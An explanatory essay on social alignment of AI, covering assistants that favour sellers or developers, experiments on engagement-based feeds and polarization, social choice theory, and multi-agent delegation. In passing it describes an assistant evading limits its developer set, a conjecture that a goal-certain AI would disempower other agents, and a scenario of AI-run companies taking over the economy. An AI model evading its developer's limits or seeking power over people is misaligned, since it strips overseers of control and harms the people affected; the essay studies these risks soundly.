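| It writes needlessly long adverts, for which the lab charges the website. | No | Yes | Little is at stake | Not on the list, because both firms are developers |

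Social alignment fails both when the assistant hides the gearbox fault, which harms Omar, and when it lies about promotion, which harms Dana. Omar needs limits on what sellers can get the assistant to do, while Dana needs the website to stop using her own assistant against her. The four-party account distinguishes the two cases by identifying who gains and who loses in each.

It also depends heavily on what "disproportionately" means, since a seller's assistant should presumably favour the seller to some extent. Gabriel and Keeling don't think that adding up gains and losses can settle how much favour is too much, partly because people have rights, such as privacy, that others' gains may not outweigh. They would judge proportion by principles that emerge from fair public deliberation. Their account therefore depends on society reaching a view, as Korinek and Balwit's does.

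Each of the four parties could gain at the expense of any of the other three, which makes twelve possible cases. Gabriel and Keeling list six, and do not claim that the list is complete. They discuss two others and find them less troubling. Strong privacy protections might favour users at the developer's expense, but the resulting product would be unprofitable rather than immoral. A user might also frustrate the assistant's goals, which doesn't matter morally if, as they assume, the assistant has no moral standing.

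The list omits the case of an assistant that gains at its developer's expense, for example by evading the limits the developer has set. Korinek and Balwit's simpler scheme covers this case. If the developer is the operator, this would be an obvious failure of direct alignment.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites later work in which Gabriel and Keeling observed that standard accounts of alignment had tended to leave out the case of developers who gain at users' expense. This case is easy to miss if one thinks of alignment as a matter between one person and one AI system, because that leaves out the company that built the system. The paper proposes that developers owe their users the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or lawyer who must act in another person's interest. These duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and candour would forbid the lie about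 paid promotion. They would protect Omar less, just as a lawyer's loyalty to her client does little to protect the other side.

### Does the feed serve its users?

The engagement-maximizing feed can also be examined by asking who loses. Korinek's Brookings article listed teenage girls' body-image problems among Facebook's failures of social control, along with outrage and echo chambers that could weaken democracy. In the four-party account, the body-image problems harm users, while weaker democracy would harm society. Korinek also mentioned that Facebook tried to encourage "meaningful social interaction" in 2018 but ended up promoting more outrage, which suggests that the feed sometimes failed the company as well.

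Korinek and Balwit end their paper by citing social networks that increase polarization as a social alignment failure that has already happened. Researchers have since tested parts of this claim in experiments, mostly on Twitter (now X).

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined whether such a feed gives users what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

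The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. (On a bell curve, a shift of that size moves something from the middle to about the 59th percentile.) The tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

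For each tweet, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, participants liked tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred it, even though participants said they didn't want the political tweets it chose.

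This is only modest evidence that the company gained at its users' expense. The algorithm's selection made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but it also made them happier, and overall they slightly preferred it. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a survey rather than scrolling past them. The audit also covered a single point in time, so it could not detect how the algorithm changes what people write or whom they follow over the years.

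Milli and colleagues also constructed a third feed from the ten tweets each participant rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Giving users what they say they want may therefore stop a feed from favouring the company at users' expense, but the feed may still favour users at the expense of people they dislike.

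The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so they may have lacked civil tweets from the other side. When they also tried breaking ties between tweets that users had rated equally by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell greatly without people seeing more of their own side. A feed could therefore follow users' ratings and still treat others better, but someone had to choose to design it that way.

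### Do hostile posts polarize people?

Political scientists use the term "affective polarization" for hostility towards the opposing party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether posts in a feed can cause it. The ten-day experiment involved 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It did not need X's cooperation because a browser extension reordered each person's feed as it loaded.

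In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model scored each political post on eight factors, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After leaving all feeds unchanged for three days, they moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others' feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same.

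Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to the rise in partisan animosity in the United States over about three years. That sounds more dramatic than two points out of 100, though the effects came from only one week.

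In surveys inside the feed, users' anger also fell by about five points out of a hundred when they saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by about as much when they saw more. These effects on emotions had disappeared by the follow-up survey. It took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

This experiment shows that hostile posts can polarize readers, but the researchers chose the rankings themselves, so it doesn't show how much X's own algorithm polarizes them. They found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. So an engagement-based algorithm may promote hostile posts partly because it promotes political posts in general.

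In the preprint, moving hostile posts up or down had no statistically significant effect on how long people spent on X, how often they visited, or how often they reposted and liked posts. If that holds at scale, a company could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, and even an operator like Mark, who cares only slightly about other people, would have reason to do so. The finding is tentative because reposts and likes differed in the direction one would expect if hostility attracts engagement, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. A platform that depends on advertising would probably want a longer test. Reducing hostility this way also would not require deleting posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

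### What happens when people switch the algorithm off, or on

Guess and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become less polarized when they stop using a feed algorithm. During the 2020 US election, they worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' algorithmic feeds on both platforms with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content that people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Guess and colleagues measured polarization between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, so a very short trial does not by itself explain the lack of an effect.

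Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching an algorithm off may not undo its initial effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

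Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made people's opinions more conservative, while switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Among those who switched it on, policy priorities moved by 0.11 standard deviations and views on the war in Ukraine moved by 0.12 in a pro-Kremlin direction. About 25 per cent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

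But a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization hardly changed when people switched the algorithm on (−0.004 standard deviations) or off (0.002). Switching also had no significant effect on their well-being.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may be due to whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds also contained more of these activists' posts. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of using it therefore still follows many of the accounts it led her to. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how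 much they like to be in control, which could account for some of the difference.

### How well supported is the claim?

The experiments support parts of the claim that engagement-based feeds polarize people. Twitter's algorithm selected more hostile political tweets than a chronological feed would have shown, and hostile posts can make people feel colder towards the other party. But neither of the experiments that switched a real algorithm on or off found a change in affective polarization. Korinek and Balwit's statement that social networks increase polarization is stronger than this evidence supports, at least if it refers to ranking algorithms.

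These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Piccardi and colleagues reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, whereas X's algorithm raised the share of political posts only from about 47 per cent in the chronological feed to about 50 per cent. Small changes in what people read may affect polarization too little to detect. The platform as a whole could also matter more than the order of its posts. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people became less politically polarized after deactivating Facebook.

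All these experiments changed the feeds of individual users and left everyone else's alone, so they can't show what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. Politicians and activists write posts that they expect the algorithm to promote, and these posts also reach people who use chronological feeds and, through news reports and conversation, people who have never had an account. If the algorithm has made political debate nastier for everybody, it has affected both the treatment group and the control group, and comparing them won't reveal the effect.

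The evidence is therefore strongest for short-term effects on users and weakest for effects on third parties, which matter most to the argument about social alignment. The harm to adult users looks real but limited. Engagement-based ranking makes them angrier and shows them political posts they would rather not see, but seven weeks of it did not measurably reduce their well-being. The experiments provide little evidence about the teenage girls in Korinek's example, because no experiment reported on body image and both Milli's and Piccardi's teams recruited only adults.

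Users and third parties are also often the same people. A Democrat who uses X is a user when she reads her own feed, and a third party when a Republican sees a post attacking Democrats in his feed. Even if she left X, she would still have to live among people it has made colder towards her.

The clearest effect of X's own algorithm on political attitudes was to make some people's opinions more conservative. Opinions also affect third parties, because they influence how people vote. A Ukrainian refugee might consider it a serious harm if American voters turned against her country's president, while a voter who already disliked him might think the algorithm had improved public opinion. Gauthier and colleagues can measure how far opinions moved, but to judge that this made X's feed socially misaligned, society would have to agree on which opinions are better.

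## Can society's goals be stated precisely enough for an AI to follow?

Americans disagree about which political opinions a feed like X's should encourage. Korinek and Balwit start from an idealized case, which they call ideal social alignment, where such disagreement is not an obstacle. It assumes that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice the AI system could face, so that for any two options it either prefers one or finds them equally good. It also assumes that society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system.

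Under these assumptions society is the operator, so social alignment becomes a case of direct alignment. Neither assumption is realistic, and Korinek and Balwit offer the ideal as a benchmark rather than a plan. The second assumption fails whenever a private company runs the system. The first could fail even if every company wanted to do what society prefers, because society might have no preference.

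### Scoring outcomes

If society had complete preferences, a developer could try to write them down as a social welfare function, a rule that scores each possible outcome for society as a whole. Society would choose the outcome with the highest score. This idea appeals to AI developers, who already train systems to maximize a score.

The two best-known kinds of social welfare function are utilitarian and Rawlsian. A utilitarian function, also called Benthamite after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A Rawlsian or "maximin" function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person.

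Suppose a town lets an AI system run its traffic lights. The system can choose between three plans that affect three residents. The invented numbers show how well off each resident would be under each plan.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total (utilitarian score) | Lowest (Rawlsian score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express: all traffic goes down Carl's street | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Shared: traffic spreads over every street | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
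| Crawl: the lights hold everyone up | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The utilitarian ranking is Express, Shared, Crawl, while the Rawlsian ranking is Shared, Crawl, Express. If its designers had picked the utilitarian function, a system could maximize "social welfare" perfectly and still send all the traffic past Carl's house.

Designers can also combine the two concerns. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives ways of training AI systems to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. It illustrates them with people's preferences about, for example, kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. In the town, a rule that maximized the total but let nobody fall below 4 would select Shared, though somebody would still have to set that minimum.

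The earlier calculation about Mark's recommender summed dollars, which gives a utilitarian score in the special case where an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. The score then depends only on the total, regardless of who gets the money.

Korinek and Balwit point out that welfare functions usually judge an action by its consequences alone, but many people think it is wrong to lie or break a promise even when the consequences are good. A designer could subtract points for each lie, but it is hard to say how many. The scores in the table are also hard to compare between people in practice. Ana can tell the town that she prefers Express to Shared, but nobody can easily check that her 7 means the same as Ben's 7.

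### Majorities that go round in circles

Rankings avoid that problem because people only have to say which options they prefer. The town could then decide by majority vote. But in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet observed that majority votes do not always produce a consistent ranking.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) considers a content-moderation system that must decide what to do with "Napalm Girl". The famous photograph documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, a private person who is still alive. In the paper's example, the system can remove the photograph or leave it up. Suppose it can also put the photograph behind a warning, and that three people vote on what it should do.

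| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Leave it up | Warning | Remove it |
| Voter 2 | Warning | Remove it | Leave it up |
| Voter 3 | Remove it | Leave it up | Warning |

Voter 3 thinks that warnings only attract attention. Voters 1 and 3 prefer leaving the photograph up over adding a warning. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a warning over removal. Voters 2 and 3 prefer removal over leaving it up. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the system does, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

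Holding the votes one after another only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the voters first choose between leaving the photograph up and adding a warning, and then between the winner and removal, removal wins. If they first choose between adding a warning and removal, and then between the winner and leaving the photograph up, leaving it up wins.

### Arrow's theorem

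In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and proved that none of them satisfies all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The method works for any combination of individual rankings. | Methods that work only when people's opinions happen to fit together |
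| Society's ranking is complete, and it is transitive: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. | Majority voting on each pair, which can go in circles, and any method that leaves some pairs unranked |
| If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B. | A ranking that custom or a developer has fixed in advance |
| Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). | Methods that award points for an option's position in each person's list |
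| There is no dictator, meaning one person whose every preference becomes society's. | Copying one person's ranking |

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, say that the usual lesson is to relax the fourth condition. (Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.) Relaxing it lets in many methods, and they can disagree. In their example, 23 voters rank three options. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three respected methods then produce three different winners:

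- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. Its supporters' votes pass to their second choices, and A wins.
- Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, A's over B. B wins.

The same votes show what relaxing the fourth condition involves. Nine of the voters rank B first, C second and A third. If they moved A above C, the Borda count would give A 29 points and put it ahead of B, even though no voter had changed their preference between A and B.

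Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's result might not apply to AI systems. He traces the result to two constraints: nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and voters need a reason to be honest. An AI system that could measure welfare on a common scale would not need rankings and could use a welfare function like the ones in the town.

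The second constraint, that people may answer dishonestly to influence the result, is harder to escape. Conitzer and colleagues describe a person who would rate an AI system's answer 3 out of 10 but expects two others to rate it 6. If the developer uses the average, she can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. Using the median would make this kind of exaggeration pointless, because the median would stay at 6 whatever she reported. But every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, and people who know that an AI system is learning from their feedback have the same incentives as voters.

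### Ratings are votes too

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, this procedure assumes a single true standard behind all the ratings and treats disagreement as noise. When people really disagree, training still merges their preferences, by a method nobody openly chose. In some standard versions, that method amounts to a Borda count.

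This matters because the Borda count handles near-duplicates badly. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem using a simpler voting method, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins. Suppose 52 per cent of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and each gets 26 per cent, the Indian restaurant wins. This mistake is unlikely when choosing a restaurant, but chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys a growing body of work that tests training methods against such requirements and identifies when the methods provably fail.

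In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem. He argues that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically, so two companies whose raters have the same preferences could end up with different models. He wants developers to publish the voting rules they use. He also concludes that RLHF can't produce a model aligned with everybody, and that developers should build models for particular groups and purposes instead.

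His case for publishing the rules is convincing, since the example of the 23 voters shows how much depends on the rules. But Arrow's theorem does not rule out democratic methods. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat every voter equally. Each lacks some property one might want, so a developer has to choose among them and should be able to defend the choice.

### Acting on what people agree about

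Korinek and Balwit accept that society has no complete ranking of options for an AI system to follow, and propose that it follow society's incomplete ranking instead. People may all agree that A is better than B and that A is better than C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Such a ranking is a partial ordering, which is consistent but leaves some pairs of options unranked. An AI system is socially aligned if "its choices correspond to the partial ordering implied by social preferences", and violates social alignment if it chooses an option that society generally agrees is worse than an available alternative.

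In the town, Ana, Ben and Carl are all better off under Shared than under Crawl, so a system that chose Crawl when Shared was available would be socially misaligned. An aligned system could choose either Express or Shared, because Carl disagrees with the other two about which is better. The utilitarian and Rawlsian functions both rank Shared above Crawl, so the town can rule out Crawl without deciding which function is right.

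Korinek and Balwit give two reasons why options may be unranked. Sometimes people agree that the choice belongs to whoever is making it, as when a company designs a new product. In other cases people are in open conflict, and any choice the system makes will be contentious. They leave such conflicts to governance, which raises the question of who has the authority to settle them.

### How near is "near-universal"?

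If agreement means unanimity, the agreed comparisons always form a partial ordering, because when everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone also prefers A to C. But one dissenter is then enough to exclude any comparison. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement, would let society rank more options. Their examples are that saving lives is good and discriminating against minorities is bad, even if a small fraction of people disagree.

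The lower standard has a drawback that they don't discuss. Suppose 100 people vote on the photograph, of whom 40 share Voter 1's ranking, 30 share Voter 2's and 30 share Voter 3's. Then 70 of them would rather leave it up than add a warning, and 70 would rather add a warning than remove it. If 70 per cent counts as general agreement, a consistent ordering must also rank leaving it up above removing it, but 60 of the 100 would rather remove it.

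This can happen because 30 people reject the first comparison and a different 30 reject the second, so only 40 accept both. A stricter standard makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it. If 95 per cent agree on each of the first two comparisons, as few as 90 per cent may agree on the third, which is still below the standard. In a large population, no standard below unanimity guarantees that the agreed comparisons form an ordering.

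A high enough standard of agreement at least rules out cycles. Suppose the agreed comparisons form a cycle through *m* options, with A above B, B above C, and so on back to A. A voter with a consistent ranking can accept at most *m* − 1 of these comparisons. Average support for a comparison is therefore at most (*m* − 1)/*m*, so at least one comparison has no more support than that. If every comparison needs the agreement of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters, such a cycle is impossible.

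A lower requirement would still allow a cycle. If the voters split into *m* equal groups, and each group's ranking starts one option further round the circle than the last group's, as the three voters' rankings did, then exactly (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters support each comparison in the cycle.

This limit comes from Eckersley's paper, although he proves it for probabilities. He considers an AI system that is unsure which ranking is correct, and ethical principles that together require a cycle of *n* comparisons. However the system distributes its confidence, it must give at least one of the principles at least a 1/*n* probability of being violated. Reading his probabilities as shares of voters gives the result above, and another of his formulas gives the 40 per cent figure.

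Agreement must exceed two-thirds with three options, 95 per cent with 20, and 99 per cent with 100. A chatbot can answer a question in a practically unlimited number of ways, so a fixed standard of near-universal agreement might not be enough. A developer could reduce the number of options by asking people about a few broad policies, such as whether to answer, answer with a warning or refuse.

These are worst cases. If the same 30 people had rejected both comparisons about the photograph, the other 70 would have accepted the third as well. Opinions about saving lives may well be like this, with the same few people dissenting every time. If so, Korinek and Balwit's suggestion works.

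An AI system can also act without a full ordering of the options. It only needs one that no sufficiently large majority would prefer to replace with another, and at least one such option exists when there are no cycles. With the 100 voters and a standard of 70 per cent, a warning is ruled out because 70 people prefer leaving the photograph up, and removal is ruled out because 70 people prefer a warning. The system would therefore leave the photograph up, although 60 of the 100 would rather remove it.

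### When society has no ranking

Korinek and Balwit treat the partial ordering as second best, while Eckersley thinks that AI systems should have incomplete goals whenever the stakes are high. He means systems that trade some people's welfare or lives against others', such as those that ration medical care, assess defendants or control weapons. Better voting methods would not be enough for these systems, because the difficulty also arises within a single person's moral views.

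He relies on work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. Many people think, for example, that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living can't be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. They also think that adding people with good lives while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse, and that an equal distribution of welfare can be better than an unequal one. Arrhenius proved that principles like these, each attractive, can produce a circular ranking. Any system that ranks all populations must therefore violate at least one of them.

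Eckersley's remedy is to leave some of the comparisons open, and he proves that leaving only one open is never enough. Suppose a system tries to break the cycle about the photograph by suspending judgment only on whether leaving it up is better than a warning. It still ranks a warning above removal and removal above leaving it up. By transitivity it must then rank a warning above leaving it up, so that comparison isn't open after all. The system has to suspend judgment on at least two of the three comparisons.

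The system must still do something when it faces options it can't rank. Eckersley suggests that it could:

- do nothing;
- ask a human;
- choose at random;
- look harder for an option that is clearly better;
- treat the options as equally good;
- do research to break the tie, if it is capable enough.

He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is often a choice too. A moderation system that does nothing, for example, leaves the photograph up. Asking a human works when decisions are few and slow, but a large platform makes too many for that. He also describes systems that estimate how likely each option is to be best. Such a system could act when one option is likely enough to be best, and ask for supervision otherwise.

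Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI system that is certain of its open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower other agents, because they might get in its way, whereas one that is uncertain about its goals would tolerate them unless they threatened many different goals. If so, the gaps in society's ranking might make AI systems safer. But he offers no proof, and a system could be unsure what is good and still be sure that more power would help it.

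### Groups, countries and the world

Smaller groups may be able to agree on more. Korinek and Balwit distinguish three spheres of social alignment, from smallest to largest: the group, such as a club, university, company or city; the country, where most laws are made; and the world. They expect less agreement as the spheres get larger, so that the partial ordering ranks fewer options.

If agreement means unanimity, adding people to a group can only reduce what it agrees about, since a newcomer can break an agreement by dissenting but can't create one that others have refused. With a lower standard, newcomers can also strengthen the majority, so larger groups agree about less only if they are more diverse.

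Small groups don't always agree, either. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a domestic robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. He doubts that it could please all of them. One reader replied that some improvements would please almost everyone, such as ending deaths from cancer. Miller answered that billions of people regard mortality as natural and good, and that even medical research can become a partisan issue. But he accepted that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

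Korinek and Balwit find near-universal agreement worldwide that AI should not cause human extinction, and that humans should take part in the most important decisions autonomous weapons make. Some groups do favour human extinction, as Miller notes, but few people would want to give them a veto.

An AI system can be aligned in one sphere and misaligned in another. Suppose an AI system improves a company's products and takes customers from a rival. The company's workers, shareholders and suppliers gain, so the system is aligned with the company, but the rival suffers a large negative externality. Korinek and Balwit still count the system as aligned with society, because society allows companies to compete as long as they obey the law and consumers benefit. If the system won customers by lying about the rival's products, society would no longer allow it. Military AI systems can also serve their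 own countries well while making the world more dangerous.

One response to limited agreement is to give each group its own AI system, as Mishra recommends. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who split up because they can't agree on a restaurant. They also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict if their goals differ, and that a national government can't easily run two systems for two halves of its population. Separate systems work best when each affects only the group it serves. Two families can have different domestic robots, but a photograph that one group's moderation system leaves up may still distress someone in another group.

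### Rights as partial agreement

Societies often use rights to act on partial agreement. People who disagree about most things can still agree that everyone has certain entitlements, and leave other choices open. Korinek and Balwit mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which gives people rights over their personal data, including a "right to be forgotten". To respect rights, an AI system must be able to identify which options they forbid, but it doesn't need society's ranking of every outcome.

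One of Miller's readers similarly proposed that an AI system obey the relevant human authority, subject to the Universal Declaration and other human rights law. The system's values wouldn't be perfect, but it would rule out the worst results, such as a government deciding to kill a citizen for convenience. Another reader objected that governments treat human rights so loosely that rigid obedience to them would transform current practice. People may agree on the words of a right but disagree about what it requires, and an AI system has to act on some interpretation.

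Rights can also clash with unanimous preferences. The economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of social choice can accept every combination of individual rankings, respect every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. His example involves *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

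If each man decides what he himself reads, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it". The preferences again form a cycle, so an AI system can't respect each man's right to choose his own reading and also follow their unanimous preference.

Mishra infers that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences, but this is too pessimistic if the model can treat users differently. One user can ask it to avoid certain stereotypes in her own conversations without affecting anyone else's. The clash arises when people care about one another's private choices, as the two men do. A society could then decide that rights come first and that nobody's preferences about other people's reading should count. That would settle what the AI system should do,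 but it would sometimes mean overriding a unanimous preference.

### Somebody has to choose the method

Baum and Slavkovik argue, against Conitzer and colleagues, that developers can't avoid moral judgments by asking the public. Somebody must still decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them, and each of these is a moral decision. The developer has only moved the moral problem, often somewhere nobody can see it, such as inside a trained model. The example of the 23 voters supports this argument, because the person who chooses the counting method can determine who wins. Großmann likewise says that proposals to rely on a fair process replace the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process.

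The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Conitzer and colleagues also ask who should give feedback. They note that small children and animals would need others to speak for them, and they leave open whether more experienced raters should count for more. They propose that a jury rank a model's possible answers and that an explicit rule combine the rankings before training begins. Choosing the rule would still be a moral decision, but outsiders could see it and object to it.

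Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that designers must make such decisions at the start and can't "let the AI figure it out". A system told to find out what society wants needs to know whose wishes count. Even to ask the public who should be included, it would first have to decide whom to ask.

Even a well-chosen method depends on the opinions that go into it. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI systems that follow those values. X's feed has shifted some users' political opinions. A company that controlled a feed like this might shift public opinion in its own favour, and AI systems that faithfully followed public opinion would then serve the company.

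## Is it better to divide the problem by the number of people and AI systems?

Korinek and Balwit distinguish alignment with one operator from alignment with everybody. They say less about the cases in between, such as a family that shares a robot, or about what happens when many AI systems interact. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, instead divide the problem by the number of people and AI systems. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures between a person and her AI system from failures between the systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds the companies and markets that shape what operators want.

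### Counting people and systems

Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they name the number of people first.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One stakeholder** | Single/single: Tim asks his phone to call Jon. | Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of delivery robots. |
| **Several stakeholders** | Multi/single: a family shares a domestic robot. | Multi/multi: rival banks run trading systems in the same market. |

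A single stakeholder can be a person, or an institution united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that standard.

In every case people need to understand the systems, instruct them, and regain control if something goes wrong, but these tasks change as the number of systems grows. Shutting down one system may be safe when shutting down many at once is not, just as a hospital can manage without one doctor for a day but not without all of them. A shutdown order may also reach most of the systems and miss a few, which Critch and Krueger compare to pilots taking off while the air traffic controllers are on strike. A developer who tests the off switch on one system at a time would discover neither problem.

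Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment" because alignment for a group could mean either that each system serves its own stakeholder or that all the systems together serve everyone. Korinek and Balwit's terms separate these two meanings well. But Korinek and Balwit classify both a robot that can't please a whole family and a market crash caused by a thousand trading systems as social misalignment, even though the first problem requires a way to settle the family's disagreements and the second requires rules for how the systems deal with one another.

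Counting people and AI systems also leaves out some of the people affected, because it includes only those who delegate. Mark and his recommender are a single/single case no matter how many voters the recommender polarizes. A perfect solution to single/single delegation would not help those voters.

### How one system becomes many

Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful AI system would serve a single stakeholder for long. Outsiders would want some control over it. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never discussed this because they didn't expect to succeed. They could also sell copies for profit, and rival researchers would try to build their own systems. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

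If this is right, progress on single/single delegation, the simplest case, can do harm. This research should help people understand the more complicated cases, but it also lets companies release systems sooner, and those systems will interact with each other before anyone has studied how they do so.

In their most extreme example, companies run entirely by AI systems take over mining, manufacturing and finance, and trade mainly with one another. People lose their economic leverage, and this economy's waste and resource use could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for them. No one would have decided to deploy the economy as a whole, so it would have no operator to hold responsible. The two-level split starts from an operator, so it fits this case poorly.

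People might manage these interactions without new technical methods. In 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to ban CFC production. Engineers also agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy. As examples of failure, Critch and Krueger cite the First World War, in which generals had not worked out how to fight with or against the machine gun, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the stock market. They think it wise to prepare for similar failures with AI, though they don't predict whether these will happen.

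The examples differ in how much time people had to respond. Diplomats could spend years on CFCs because the damage built up slowly. Nobody could have negotiated a treaty during the flash crash, so any protection had to be in place beforehand. AI systems that act within seconds will be more like the trading algorithms.

### Who will pay for the research?

Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI concerned single/single delegation. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch also discussed research areas that commercial incentives may not address.

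The commercial argument is that customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores them, so a developer that makes its assistant follow instructions better will sell more of it. The ability to work safely alongside competitors' assistants is harder to sell, and the competitors would benefit from it without paying. Critch and Krueger quote a similar argument that human extinction is a market failure, because an individual who pays to reduce the risk gets no noticeable benefit in return.

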